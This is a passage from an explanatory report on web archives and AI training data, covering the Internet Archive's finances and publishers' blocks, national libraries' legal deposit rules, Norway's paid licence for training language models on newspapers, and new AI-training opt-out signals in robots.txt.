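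The Archive's tax filings allow a better guess. Its 2023 return, also on Siviq, lists $9.1 million in "Settlement Expenses & Accruals" and a liability of $9.04 million for "contingencies". The return does not name a lawsuit, but the book case fits best because the Archive and the publishers had agreed on a payment in 2023, while the labels' case had just begun. At the end of 2024, a few weeks after the book case closed, the liability was gone from the accounts and the Archive's savings had fallen by $6.2 million.

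If this reading is right, the book case cost about $9 million, not including the Archive's own legal fees. The Archive's legal fees for all matters were $1.0 million in 2023 and $2.2 million in 2024. The Archive also withdrew more than 500,000 books from lending.

There is less evidence about any payment to the labels. The Archive's spending rose by $4.3 million in 2025, the year of that settlement, but the total does not show whether the increase included such a payment.

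### Income and spending

| Year | Income | Spending | Donations and grants | Paid services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $29.4 million | $25.3 million | $22.1 million | $7.2 million |
| 2022 | $30.5 million | $25.8 million | $23.1 million | $6.8 million |
| 2023 | $23.7 million | $32.7 million | $16.1 million | $7.3 million |
| 2024 | $26.8 million | $23.5 million | $18.3 million | $7.4 million |
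| 2025 | $23.7 million | $27.8 million | Not itemised | Not itemised |

The 2025 totals come from Grantable's *Internet Archive*, which also lists an unexplained investment loss of $4.7 million that year. Without the loss, income would have been about $28.4 million, so the fall in 2025 doesn't necessarily mean donors gave less.

Donations and grants supplied 68% of the Internet Archive's income in 2024. Grantmakers whose gifts appear in tax filings gave $9.3 million between 2020 and 2025, about a tenth of what the Archive raised in donations over that period. The largest of these grantmakers were the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which gave $3.5 million, and the Mellon Foundation, which gave $2.1 million, according to Grantable. The Silicon Valley foundation mostly passes on money from donors who hold accounts with it, so the original donor is often unknown. Neither foundation is an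 AI developer, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic gave Common Crawl a third of its 2024 income.

The Archive also sells services, which brought in 27% of its income in 2024. Scanning books for other institutions earned $2.1 million of this. Libraries and universities also pay the Archive to crawl sites for their own collections through Archive-It. The return doesn't list income from this work separately, but it presumably falls under "Fees for Service" ($4.6 million) or "Archive Fees" ($0.6 million). If so, paid crawling earned at most $5.3 million, or a fifth of the Archive's income.

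More than half of the Archive's spending in 2024, $13.0 million, went to a related charity that supplies its staff. The Archive saves a great deal of money by running its own storage. It held about 99 petabytes in 2024, including books and recordings. At the commercial price of two cents per gigabyte a month, storing this would cost almost $24 million a year, slightly more than the Archive's total spending. But its equipment, which cost $11.6 million, had a book value of only $0.6 million by the end of 2024. Unless a related organisation is buying new machines, the Archive will need to replace many of its existing ones.

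The Internet Archive has little money in reserve. At the end of 2024, its assets exceeded its debts by less than $1 million, and it owed $7.3 million to two related organisations. In 2025, it spent $4.1 million more than it took in.

### How people reach the pages

Anyone can open a capture in the Wayback Machine without an account or a fee. Google's search results have linked to the Wayback Machine since September 2024, after Google stopped offering its own cached copies. Programs can also look up and request captures automatically through the Archive's APIs.

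Copying pages from the Internet Archive in bulk is harder than reading them one at a time. Mark Graham, who directs the Archive's Wayback Machine, writes in Techdirt's *Preserving The Web Is Not The Problem. Losing It Is* (2026) that the Wayback Machine is "built for human readers". The Archive limits how fast a visitor can make requests, filters traffic and watches for new patterns of scraping. It also prevents bulk downloading of some sites' pages and works with Cloudflare, a company that manages web traffic, to monitor bots. Its terms of use permit only scholarship and research.

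Limits of this kind slow a scraper down but may not stop it. If the Archive allowed each internet address one page a second (an invented figure), a company that wanted 16 million pages, the number of records that The New York Times found in Common Crawl, would need 185 days using one address but less than three days using 64.

In May 2023, tens of thousands of requests a second from 64 machines rented from Amazon knocked the Internet Archive offline for about an hour. After the Archive blocked them, a second group of machines started doing the same. Graham later attributed the traffic to an AI company, which apologised, stopped and made a donation. The episode shows that an AI developer was willing to take text from the Archive faster than its servers could handle. It is not evidence that anyone has copied news articles from the Wayback Machine in bulk, because the company was after the text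 of public-domain books.

### Do AI datasets contain its pages?

Pages from the Internet Archive do appear in AI training data, though in the best-documented case they probably got there indirectly, through Common Crawl. The Next Web's *News publishers are blocking the Internet Archive’s Wayback Machine* cites a 2023 Washington Post analysis that found Archive data in major training sets. The Post examined C4, a dataset Google filtered from one Common Crawl snapshot. The Wayback Machine's address ranked 187th among the roughly 15 million sites in C4.

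Google could get these pages from Common Crawl without scraping the Wayback Machine itself. Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, had visited the Wayback Machine like any other website and copied its captures. A newspaper that blocked CCBot could therefore still have its articles in Common Crawl's files, copied from the Archive's site. The Archive could close this route by blocking CCBot, and publishers would not have to stop the Archive from preserving their articles.

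### The publishers' blocks

Reddit barred the Wayback Machine in 2025 over similar concerns about AI, according to Fortune (2026). Late that year, The New York Times introduced what Graham called a "hard block." The block uses technical measures beyond robots.txt, so the Archive's crawler cannot simply ignore it.

The Guardian took a milder approach. It worked with the Archive to limit access after finding in its server logs that the Archive was a frequent visitor. Robert Hahn, the Guardian's head of business affairs, was mainly worried about the APIs, which he called "an obvious place" for AI companies to plug in their machines. He considered the Wayback Machine "less risky" because its data is not as well structured, according to Pixel Envy's *Publishers Are Restricting Internet Archive, Access Attempting to Avoid A.I. Scraping*.

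Nieman Lab, a Harvard publication about journalism, reported these restrictions in January 2026. It also checked the robots.txt files of 1,167 news sites and found that 241 disallowed at least one crawler associated with the Archive. USA Today Co. owned about 80% of those 241 sites, so they represent far fewer than 241 independent decisions.

The number of news sites limiting the Internet Archive's access had risen to 382 by May, Deck and Tameez (2026) reported for Nieman Lab in *More than 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive’s access*. Of the 382 sites, 342 were local and 93% were American. Five of the seven largest local newspaper owners in the United States had sites in the count, including McClatchy, Advance Local and two subsidiaries of the hedge fund Alden Global Capital.

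Some of the increase comes from a wider search. Between the two counts, Nieman Lab added crawler names to its list and checked sites outside the original database. Some of the 141 extra sites may therefore already have had a block in January, but the number is unknown.

Some of the blocks may also have no effect. Graham told Deck and Tameez that the Wayback Machine does not use several of the crawlers that publishers name. One is "ia_archiver-web.archive.org", which Nieman Lab kept in its count because publishers believe it belongs to the Archive. Another is "ia_archiverbot", the basis for a widely repeated figure of 23 major news sites that block the Archive. A site that names only these crawlers has shown that it wants to keep the Archive out but has not blocked it.

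The May count appears to be the latest. In June, Hackaday's *News Sites Are Blocking Internet Archive Over AI Scraping Fears* (2026) mentioned a blanket block by The Atlantic. It also said that The Baltimore Banner had a different motive, the worry that chatbots would cite its work improperly. European media are on the list too, according to heise online's *Fighting AI training*.

### What the blocks protect

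The publishers argue that the Archive lets AI companies get around crawler blocks and paywalls. Even if a newspaper uses both against OpenAI, a developer can still get an article from the Archive if it has a free copy. A Times spokesperson told Nieman Lab that the Wayback Machine provides "unfettered access to Times content", including to AI companies. Another said that AI companies are already using Times articles from the Archive to compete with the newspaper.

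There is little evidence for that second claim, and "unfettered" is wrong because the Archive limits downloads. No publisher has confirmed to Deck and Tameez that an AI company has taken its articles from the Wayback Machine. But an outsider would struggle to prove such scraping, because developers keep their training data secret and only the Archive can see its own traffic. The C4 finding and the 2023 overload make the publishers' fear reasonable, though neither shows that a company used the Wayback Machine to get news.

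Graham calls the concern "understandable, but unfounded". He argues that the danger lies in how people get pages out of the Archive, which the Archive controls, and not in its collecting them. He also concedes that its systems could be better. That concession matters because publishers cannot check how well the limits work. The Archive could answer much of the criticism by publishing figures on the scraping attempts it detects and stops, or by letting an independent auditor test its defences.

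Mullin mainly objects that blocking the Archive will damage the historical record without settling anything about AI. He compares the blocking to a newspaper forbidding libraries to keep copies. The Archive isn't building commercial AI systems, and publishers who object to AI training can sue the companies that are, as the Times has done.

A block on crawling leaves old captures in place, as it does at Common Crawl, so the regional newspaper can protect only its future articles. The block removes one way a developer might get those articles, but the developer may still find the text through another crawler or on a site that republished it.

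For the same reason, Mullin exaggerates when he says publishers are "erasing the historical record". But the gaps will matter more every year, because news sites edit and remove stories, sometimes without notice, and the Archive often has the only copy of the earlier version.

Reporters already depend on such copies. More than 200 journalists have signed a petition supporting the Archive. One of them, B.J. Mendelson, covers a part of New York State where several newspapers have closed. He says his work would be "incredibly difficult" without their archived articles. Wikipedia links to more than 2.6 million news articles in the Archive, by its staff's count. The Archive also tracks deleted government pages. Six weeks into the Trump administration that took office in January 2025, it had catalogued some 73,000 pages that had disappeared from federal websites, according to OPB's *A peek inside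 the busy home of the Internet Archive* (2025).

The harm to the record is therefore better documented than the leak the blocks are meant to stop. That harm falls mostly on people who had no part in the dispute, while a publisher that blocks the Archive loses little. Local news is the most exposed because it makes up nine-tenths of the sites in the May count and fewer people keep other copies of it.

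Publishers could preserve their own articles instead. The Archive and two journalism organisations began training 33 news outlets to do this in December 2025 and hope to reach 300 newsrooms by the end of 2027, according to Techdirt's *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive* (2026). This would help when a newspaper changes owners or redesigns its site, but much less when a reader suspects the newspaper of rewriting a story, because the newspaper would control the only copy.

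A delay would meet more of the concerns on both sides. The Archive could capture the article on the day it appears, keep it closed for a few years, and then open it to readers one page at a time. The newspaper would keep its sales while the article is new, and historians would still get a copy that the newspaper could not alter. A developer would have to wait for the text, which is most valuable to it when new. But the newspaper would have to trust the Archive to keep the closed copies secure, and the Archive would have to pay to store pages that nobody could read yet.

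## What may national libraries do with the web pages they collect?

Unlike Common Crawl and the Internet Archive, many national libraries are required by law to copy the web, so they need neither a publisher's permission nor a fair use defence. But the same laws usually let very few people read the copies, and rarely mention AI training.

Norway has gone furthest towards using a national collection for AI. Its government pays newspapers so that the national library can train language models on their articles and give the models away. The payments began in 2026 and cover newspaper text, not the library's web archive as a whole.

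### How legal deposit reaches the web

Legal deposit has existed in English law since 1662, according to the British Library's *Electronic legal deposit material available* (2026). It began with printed works, which publishers could send to the library. A website has no finished edition to send and may change every hour, so deposit laws for the web let the library copy it with a crawler without infringing copyright.

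Each law also has to define which pages belong to the country. Britain's 2013 regulations cover sites with a British domain name and sites whose publisher does at least some of the work in Britain. If an article is behind a login, the library can require the publisher to let its crawler in. Denmark's 2004 law gives the Royal Danish Library similar powers. The library's crawler ignores robots.txt because many important Danish sites use that file to keep crawlers out.

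A Danish regional newspaper could therefore block the crawlers of every AI company and the Internet Archive, and the national library would still preserve its site. The 342 local news sites that now limit the Internet Archive's access would leave a much smaller gap in the record if the United States had a law like Denmark's.

Publishers get strict limits on reading in return. In Britain, a reader has to register, travel to one of six deposit libraries and use a computer there. Each library may show a given item on only one screen at a time, as if it were a printed book. Readers may not download, email, or copy and paste the text, or take screenshots or photographs of it. These rules protect publishers' sales, but they also rule out bulk analysis by readers, because a program has to copy text to analyse it.

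Restricting access to a few buildings has another drawback. A cyberattack in October 2023 shut down the British Library's systems, and readers could not see any electronic deposit material until April 2026. The library then restored journals and books catalogued before the attack, but the UK Web Archive was still unavailable. For at least two and a half years, nobody could read Britain's deposited web pages, even in a reading room.

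### Five countries compared

| Country | Legal basis | Who may read | Bulk analysis | AI training | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 2013 deposit regulations | Registered readers on library computers; web archive still offline in April 2026 | Not by readers | No permission in the regulations | The six deposit libraries, mostly with public money |
| Denmark | Deposit law of 2004 | Researchers with an approved project | By arrangement with the library | No general permission | The state |
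| Netherlands | No deposit law; the library picks sites, and owners can object | Visitors to the national library | By arrangement with the library | Public-domain text only for GPT-NL; protected text closed to commercial training | The state |
| United States | No general web deposit; the Library of Congress picks sites and notifies owners or asks them | Much of it open online after a year | Some published datasets | No licence from the library; developers rely on fair use | Congress |
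| Norway | Deposit law that covers digital publications | Researchers whom the library admits | On the library's systems | By the library itself, on newspapers more than a year old | The state, including 45 million kroner a year to newspapers |

The United States requires the deposit of published works but exempts most works that appear only online. The Library of Congress can demand some online periodicals and e-books, but it has no general right to harvest the web. A broader law might face a constitutional objection. In 2023, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled for Valancourt Books, a small publisher that had refused to hand over free printed copies, holding that the demand took its property without compensation. A law for the web might survive the same challenge because a crawler makes a new copy without taking the publisher's own.

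Norway's web archive is large for a country of 5.6 million people. Nasjonalbiblioteket's annual report, *Årsrapport 2025*, counts 54.9 billion web addresses at the end of 2025, 9.4 billion of them added that year. The count probably includes images and scripts as well as pages. Almost nobody outside the library has been able to use the archive. The WebData project, which began in 2025 with funding from the national research council, is meant to give researchers access for the first time. Under the National Library of Norway's *Terms and Conditions*, they may not copy data from the library's systems without a prior agreement.

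The state gave the library 859 million kroner for ordinary operations in 2025. At ten kroner to the dollar, that is more than three times the Internet Archive's income, although the library also looks after books, films and broadcasts. A national library has a steadier income than either American archive, but it depends on one funder, the government.

European librarians are still finding out what their own institutions do about AI. In July 2026, the Conference of European National Librarians (CENL) asked each national library to give one coordinated answer to a survey by 15 August. CENL's *Text Datasets and AI Models* (2026) says the survey covers any collection of text a library offers for computational use, from bulk downloads to controlled access, and how these collections relate to commercial and non-commercial AI models. CENL plans to use the answers in a white paper on how libraries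 create, govern and share such datasets, but the announcement gives no publication date.

The libraries' strategies offer little guidance. Melissa Terras, a professor of digital cultural heritage at Edinburgh, collected the mission statements of 38 European libraries for an essay in Oehlschläger and Wenzel's *Artificial Intelligence Meets Cultural Heritage* (2025). In 150,000 words, she found 15 mentions of AI across 10 documents.

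### The Dutch library and GPT-NL

The KB, the national library of the Netherlands, gives only public-domain text to GPT-NL, a government-backed Dutch language model, and its limits on commercial use apply to copyrighted material. Authors Alliance's *Library and Archives 101* originally stated that the KB had closed its main digital collections to commercial AI training while giving the same material to GPT-NL. The case drew attention because the KB appeared to be favouring a national model. The author later corrected the statement. As he understands it, publishers and collecting societies that have agreements with the KB demanded the limits on commercial use.

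According to the corrected account, the KB is mainly keeping its promises to copyright owners. But public-domain text is a poor substitute for their work. Copyright in Europe generally lasts until 70 years after the author's death, so most public-domain text is old, and hardly any web pages are old enough to qualify. A model trained on public-domain text would learn little about the Netherlands since the mid-twentieth century.

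Government websites are the main exception, since many official texts have no copyright. The Målfrid 2025 dataset from Norway's national library contains 2.4 billion tokens from state websites, including text in three Sámi languages. That is less than 1% as much text as OpenAI used to train GPT-3. A library that wants a model to cover recent events or ordinary speech needs protected text, and therefore an exception in copyright law or a licence.

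### Why Norway decided to pay

On 8 December 2023, Norway's culture ministry asked the national library to study the use of copyrighted text in Norwegian language models, according to NTNU's *The project “MIMIR” on copyrighted content*. The study, called Mímir, found that Norwegian newspapers and books improved the models. The government then set aside money for newspapers, and on 19 December 2025 the library signed an agreement with Kopinor, which licenses the copying of published works on behalf of Norwegian authors and publishers.

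EU law lets research and heritage institutions mine text for research without a licence, but this exception is about copying text for analysis. Norway paid because it wanted to publish the resulting models for anyone to use, including companies. *Development of Large Language Models* (2025), an article on copyright law for research libraries, argues that a plan to release a model should not disqualify a library from the exception. It also finds that the exceptions deal only with the training phase and that legal uncertainty remains.

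Norway is outside the EU but adopts much of its law, though it had been slow to adopt the mining exceptions. In June 2026, its parliament was still considering a bill to introduce them, according to TONO's *Input to the Bill on Amendments to the Intellectual Property Act* (2026). TONO, which represents composers and songwriters, told the committee that a broad exception with an opt-out does not work. The library could not rely on the exceptions to build a public service because they were not yet in Norwegian law. Once they are in force, the library may have less reason to pay, but it would still need to be sure it could release the models.

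### What the agreement allows

Kopinor's *Agreement on the use of copyright-protected material* lists 23 organisations on the rights holders' side, including the journalists' union and the Norwegian Media Businesses' Association (MBL), which represents newspaper publishers. The agreement covers the text of newspapers published in Norway, but not pictures, magazines or the specialist press.

The agreement can also apply to people whom none of these organisations represents, through an extended collective licence. If the state approves Kopinor as sufficiently representative, the law extends the deal to other owners of the same kind of work. Without this, the library would have to trace every freelancer who sold an article to a local paper. If the law turns out not to extend this far, the library and Kopinor will split the cost of claims from unrepresented owners equally. Kopinor has to cover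 most other claims over uses that the library has paid for.

The clause about dates is badly worded. It covers publications "up to one year from the date of publication", and the Norwegian original, Kopinor's *Avtale om bruk av opphavsrettslig beskyttet materiale i trening av norske språkmodeller* (2026), has the same wording. Read literally, this might let the library use only articles less than a year old. But Kopinor describes the licence as covering articles more than a year old, and the National Library of Norway reads it the same way, counting the year back from the release of each model, so the cut-off moves forward over time. The delay protects the newspapers while their articles are worth most, much as a closed period at the Internet Archive might.

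The agreement treats the text and the models very differently:

- **The text** stays with the library, which may not share it with outsiders. Norwegian universities may train research models on it where the library has the legal power to let them. A company that wants the text has to get permission from the rights holders first, and the library will then help to deliver it.
- **The models** are free for anyone, in any country, including for commercial use. But they must be general models. The library may not train or release a specialised model that can deliver news services.

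Users of the models have to accept the National Library of Norway's *NB-License* (2026). It bans deliberate attempts to make a model reproduce its training text, and services for the public whose "primary purpose" is to replace the newspapers, for instance by summarising them. These conditions also bind anyone who receives a modified version, or a new model trained to imitate the original. The newspapers in the agreement may build news services themselves.

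A company could therefore use a Norwegian model to answer customers' letters or translate contracts, but it could not sell a daily digest that replaces a subscription to Aftenposten, the large Oslo newspaper. The licence also seems to allow a general chatbot that sometimes answers questions about the news, because news is not its primary purpose, even though it could take some of the newspapers' readers.

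The National Library of Norway has to watch for breaches of its model licence and act on them. According to its *FAQ on the model license* (2026), it first warns the user, then ends the licence if the breach continues. This will work best against a Norwegian business with a known name and address. The library has no technical means of taking back a model that someone abroad has already downloaded.

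Publishers and journalists can withdraw their work at any time, but only from future training. They can also list individual articles for removal, such as those that are defamatory or reveal private information. Every three months, the library has to delete the listed items from its training text and record the deletions, and the rights holders can ask to see that record. Common Crawl has no comparable procedure, and its dispute with publishers might have gone better if it had one.

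The agreement runs for at least two years. The earliest either side can give ordinary notice is September 2027, which would end the agreement on 1 January 2028. After that, it continues a year at a time. Either side can leave at once if the basic assumptions behind the deal change. The library's assumption is that the text left after any withdrawals will still represent Norwegian newspapers fairly. Models the library has already released stay available even if the deal ends, so the newspapers cannot threaten to have them withdrawn when negotiating the next price.

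### What the newspapers get

The price is 45 million kroner a year, or about $4.5 million, and it rises with consumer prices. Nobody had a market price to go by, and MBL's head of legal affairs, Pernille Børset, says that it was hard to settle on an amount and that the association will assess whether it is right, as Greger (2026) reports in *Historisk KI-avtale gir norske journalister flere tusen på konto før jul*.

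The figures in the National Library of Norway's *The Mimir Project Technical Report* (2025) imply that the study used about 47 million newspaper texts still in copyright. If the agreement covers a similar number, the state is paying about one krone (roughly ten US cents) per text each year. The price per text is lower if the library now uses more of its collection than the study did.

Publishers keep half of the money, and the other half goes to the journalists who write, whether or not they belong to the union. After setting aside sums for freelancers and the news agency NTB, each newspaper divides the journalists' half equally among its writers. Aftenposten gets around 450,000 kroner. A typical payment is 2,000 to 4,000 kroner, but some writers on small papers may get close to 10,000 because they have fewer colleagues to share with.

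None of this depends on how often a writer's articles appear in the training text, or on how much they helped a model. Dag Idar Tryggestad, who leads the union, told Greger that individual payments would need their own staff and cost millions of kroner. His argument is good, because nobody can measure with any confidence what one article adds to a model. A more exact division would therefore cost a lot without being much fairer.

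The deal's 45 million kroner made up 17% of the record 263 million that Kopinor paid out in September, according to Digi.no's *Rekordutbetaling til norske forfattere og utgivere*.

### Where the Norwegian model falls short

On 10 August 2026 the library released Borealis, its first models trained on newspapers, in the two written forms of Norwegian, bokmål and nynorsk (Digi.no, *Første språkmodeller trent på norske aviser*). The models have already drawn criticism for relying on an American company. In *Norge betalte for teksten, men grunnmodellen er Googles*, Nygård-Hansen (2026) calls them an important step towards Norwegian control over AI but points out that they are built on Google's base model, although Norway paid for the text.

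Norway's agreement opens with the accusation that global technology companies have built AI largely on "unlawful use of copyrighted works". Yet the library builds on existing models, and a later clause says that the deal does not affect any earlier training of those models. Norway has therefore paid for the newspaper text it added, while the base model may have been trained on other people's text that nobody paid for. Training a competitive model from scratch would avoid this problem but cost far more, and the library's new language model section has ten staff.

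Money alone cannot provide enough training text in the Sámi languages, because a licence gives access only to text that exists in usable form. Parliament has told the library to train Sámi models too, but the library says in its annual report that a lack of training data is holding them back. Older scanning software often misread Sámi letters that Norwegian doesn't have. The library has now largely fixed this, which should help a little.

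The government could also stop paying. The 2027 budget funds the second year of the newspaper deal but not the second agreement, for books, that Kopinor and the library have negotiated. *Halvgjort er ikke velgjort, Lubna!* (2026), by the heads of Kopinor, the publishers' association and a writers' association, accuses the government of abandoning its own project halfway. These groups have a financial interest, since their members would receive the money, but they are right that newspapers cannot replace books, which contain long arguments and specialist knowledge that news articles usually lack.

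The largest obstacle to copying Norway's approach is that the agreement does not mention the web archive. The newspapers in the library's newspaper collection share the money, and they had a trade association and a union to negotiate for them. Most owners of web pages, such as bloggers, small businesses and people who post on forums, have no common representative, and an extended collective licence requires an organisation that can represent enough of the owners. Norway's method could work for news sites in other countries, and perhaps for publishers of books and journals, but it is much harder to see how it could cover the rest of the 54.9 billion addresses.

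Denmark uses the same kind of licence for a narrower purpose. The European Audiovisual Observatory (2026) describes a scheme, run by the Danish licensing body Tekst & Node, that covers literary works in AI tools for internal use, such as those in schools and companies. The scheme would not let the Royal Danish Library train a model on its web archive and release the model to the public.

### May a public library favour national developers?

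Supporters of national models argue that the market will not serve small languages well. In *Norden sammen for bedre språkmodeller* (2026), Nina Teigland of the Language Council of Norway argues that the Nordic countries should develop their own models because they are a small market for the technology giants, whose interests do not always match the region's. *Development of Large Language Models* adds that the cost of building a model for a lesser-used language may put off commercial developers altogether. National libraries already hold text for training such models, which taxpayers have paid to collect.

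Critics worry about libraries choosing their users. Authors Alliance argues that libraries have traditionally refused to sort people by purpose, partly because the line between commercial and non-commercial use is unclear. It also warns that a library that can charge for AI access has a financial reason to close previously open collections. Terras is much more hostile to the AI industry, but she too wants libraries to resist companies that offer money for privileged access.

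Under EU law, what a national library may do with the web pages it collects depends mainly on who owns the text. The Open Data Directive requires public bodies, including libraries, to offer reusable documents on terms that do not discriminate between comparable users, and it forbids most exclusive deals. For example, the Dutch national library (KB) could not normally reserve its public-domain newspapers for the language model GPT-NL and refuse them to a French start-up that wanted them for the same purpose.

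The directive does not apply to works whose copyright belongs to someone other than the library, and that includes nearly everything in a web archive. A library may pass these works on only as far as copyright law or the owners permit, and the owners can license whomever they like. If Dutch publishers want to help GPT-NL and not OpenAI, the KB can share their works with GPT-NL alone.

If a state paid for newspaper text and gave it to only one domestic company, it would give that company an advantage over its competitors and might break the EU's rules on state aid. Refusing another European company because of its nationality would raise a separate legal problem.

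Norway's arrangement largely avoids these objections. Only the library gets the text under this agreement, but its licence is not exclusive, so Google or a Norwegian start-up can also negotiate with the newspapers. Everyone gets the finished models on the same terms, except that the newspapers may also use them to build news services. The policy favours the Norwegian language more than Norwegian companies, which makes it much easier to defend in law.

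Norwegian developers may still be at a disadvantage. A large foreign company can afford to license the newspapers directly and train its own model, while a small firm in Bergen probably has to use the library's model. Authors Alliance prefers the example of Wikipedia, whose parent foundation sells companies such as Amazon and Microsoft a reliable feed of its articles and keeps the articles free for everyone else. That works because Wikipedia's authors have already licensed their text for anyone to reuse. A national library could offer its public-domain collections in the same way, but it cannot sell a feed of newspaper articles it doesn't own.

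## Do opt-outs work, and what do models lose when they are honoured?

A newspaper may be happy for historians to keep its articles but object to AI companies training on them. It can't use robots.txt to make this distinction, because robots.txt governs crawlers' visits, not what people do with the copies. Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, fetches an article once, and a hate-speech researcher, a lawyer and an AI developer can all download the same capture. A newspaper that blocks CCBot shuts out all three. If it blocks only GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler, the article still goes into Common Crawl, where OpenAI can get it.

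The owner also has to know which crawlers to name. *The Liabilities of Robots.txt* (2025) counted 143 crawler names that sites in its sample had newly banned since November 2022. Seventy-one domains banned every crawler instead.

Since 2023, Google has offered a partial opt-out called Google-Extended. Sites list it in robots.txt as they would a crawler, though no crawler uses that name. A site that disallows it opts out of Gemini training on the pages Google's crawlers collect but stays in Google Search, as Rijo (2026) explains in *Explaining Google-Extended*. The site can still appear in AI Overviews, the AI-written answers at the top of Google's search results.

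### One signal for four companies

On 30 October 2026, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they would honour a shared signal of this kind, which Kelley, in *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, had proposed. Kelley works for Anthropic. Under his proposal, the newspaper could write:

```
User-agent: CCBot
Allow: /

User-agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
```

The newspaper uses the first two lines to let Common Crawl visit and the last two to refuse everyone permission to train AI on its content, so it doesn't have to list every developer's crawler.

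According to Sasson (2026), in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*, Kelley wrote the opt-out signal as a crawler's name because Google's software discards any line in robots.txt that it doesn't recognise. A site can also exempt some pages, such as its press kit. But a rule addressed to all crawlers doesn't count as refusing training, so even a newspaper that already bans every crawler has to add the new lines to opt out.

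None of the companies had started honouring the signal when they announced it. OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* describes the effort as voluntary and says OpenAI will implement it "in the coming months". The companies will apply the signal differently. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* that at Google it will also stop Gemini from looking up the site's pages to answer a question, while Microsoft will drop two older opt-outs, NoArchive and NoCache, on 1 March 2027. Sites that rely on either older signal will lose their Microsoft opt-out then unless they switch.

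Cooper (2026) points out in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* that the proposal has no official status. Anyone can submit such a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the main body that writes internet standards, and people submit more than 1,000 a year. She thinks the lack of official status may not matter if the largest companies adopt the signal and websites follow. Her main complaint is that the proposal has no matching rule for search, although Google and Microsoft, which run almost all web search, could easily have supported one.

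It is unclear whether the signal will protect pages in archives. OpenAI's promise is about how it uses a site's content, which could include copies from Common Crawl. But its announcement does not mention archives or whether the company will check the live site before training on a capture from 2019.

### The official standard is late

The IETF set up a working group on AI preferences in January 2025 and expected it to finish that year. The group asked for final comments in September, and the response was "not one we anticipated", according to IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025). IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)* records that the group moved its deadline from August 2025 to August 2026. By March 2026 it had removed many of the disputed terms.

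That August, the group's draft was still marked as lacking consensus. Keller and Thomson (2026), in *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences*, define two uses that a site can allow or refuse, AI training and search. A newspaper that wants search but not training could state its preferences like this:

```
train-ai=n, search=y
```

The draft defines training narrowly, as changing the learned parameters of a model that generates synthetic content. A researcher could still train a program to detect hate speech, because that program only classifies text. The search category covers services that direct people to the original page, but not summaries. The group is still arguing about a third category for other AI uses, such as looking up a page to answer a question.

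The vocabulary has no category for preservation, and it doesn't specify whether a refusal made in 2026 applies to a copy made in 2019. It also doesn't force anyone to comply. Keller and Thomson write that "preferences are not a security mechanism" and leave the question of when someone must follow them to other rules, such as copyright law or a contract.

### Asking for payment

Other proposals let a site state terms instead of refusing outright.

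Creative Commons, the nonprofit behind the best-known open licences, proposed CC signals in June 2025. A site could use them to ask AI developers for credit alone, credit and a contribution of money or support, or credit and an open model. Creative Commons designed the signals around the IETF's vocabulary, so they depend on the same unfinished standard, and they rely mostly on developers' goodwill.

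Really Simple Licensing, or RSL, lets a site state its payment terms in a file that its robots.txt points to. The site can ask for payment for each crawl, a subscription, or a fee each time an AI model uses the page in an answer, but a crawler that ignores the robots.txt line can still take the page. RSL's sponsors, including Reddit and Yahoo, launched it in September 2025. Version 1.0 followed that December and included a contribution option developed with Creative Commons.

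Cloudflare's pay per crawl actually blocks crawlers that don't pay. Cloudflare handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites, so it can stop a crawler before it reaches the page. When a crawler requests an article, Cloudflare replies with a price, and the crawler receives the article only if it agrees to pay. *Charging AI Bots Decides Which Agents Can Still Cite You* (Manic, 2026) reports that Amazon now sells a similar service. Cloudflare has since added a Pay Per Use option, and Google and Microsoft also have payment schemes. *Google's AI Payment Pilot Vs. Cloudflare & Microsoft Models* (Southern, 2026) compares the three companies' approaches.

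Charging crawlers per page works badly for archives. If every site charged a tenth of a cent per page, Common Crawl would owe about $2.2 million for its November 2026 crawl, more than it spent in all of 2024. Most sites don't charge, and those that do can exempt Common Crawl, but developers can then get the same pages from its archive without paying.

Some publishers are trying contracts instead. They have added website terms that allow crawling only for search, and they plan to bill AI companies that break those terms and sue those that don't pay, according to Ponsford (*Publishers to bill AI firms for unwanted scraping*, 2026). In November, Yahoo became the first customer of the Internet Licensing Collective, which offers publishers payment when AI search uses their work (Guaglione, *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model*, 2026). That deal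 pays for current pages used in answers, whereas an archive's old captures are more useful for training.

### Who has to obey?

Common Crawl says that whoever uses the data must respect the owner's wishes. Publishers reply that the archive should not distribute their articles at all.

The new signals support Common Crawl's side of this argument. A rule against visits applies to the crawler's operator, but only someone who trains a model can break a rule against training, and Common Crawl cannot know in advance which of its users will do that. If it deleted every page whose owner refuses training, researchers whom the owner never meant to exclude would also lose access to those pages.

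But developers can't follow a preference they never receive, and a captured article comes without the site's robots.txt. The IETF group's partial remedy is to let a site send its preference along with each page. The WARC file would then keep the preference with the capture, but captures made before the site began sending it would still lack it.

Publishers also have good reason to doubt that thousands of unknown users will comply with opt-outs, because they cannot check. The EU's voluntary code of practice for AI companies commits its signatories to following machine-readable opt-outs, but its wording covers crawlers that a company runs or has others run on its behalf. That arguably leaves out text from an independent archive.

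It would be fairest if the archive kept an up-to-date list of owners' preferences and supplied it with the files, and anyone training a model applied it. Common Crawl's opt-out registry is a start, but only if users of the archive have to consult it.

Another weakness of opt-outs is that whoever runs a website controls its robots.txt, as *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) notes. A freelance journalist can't use the file to refuse training that the newspaper allows, or to permit training that the newspaper refuses.

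### How much text is restricted

Longpre and colleagues made the first large count of these restrictions. They examined 14,000 web domains that supply the training sets C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. About 4,000 were the largest sources of text, and the other 10,000 were a random sample. The researchers used archived copies from the Wayback Machine to track each site's robots.txt and terms of service from 2016 to April 2024.

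Restrictions rose steeply within a year of AI companies starting to publish the names of their crawlers in 2023. By April 2024, robots.txt fully restricted at least 5% of the text in C4, and at least 28% of the text from its most important and best-maintained sources. The share is probably higher for those sources because large publishers have staff to update the file and more to lose.

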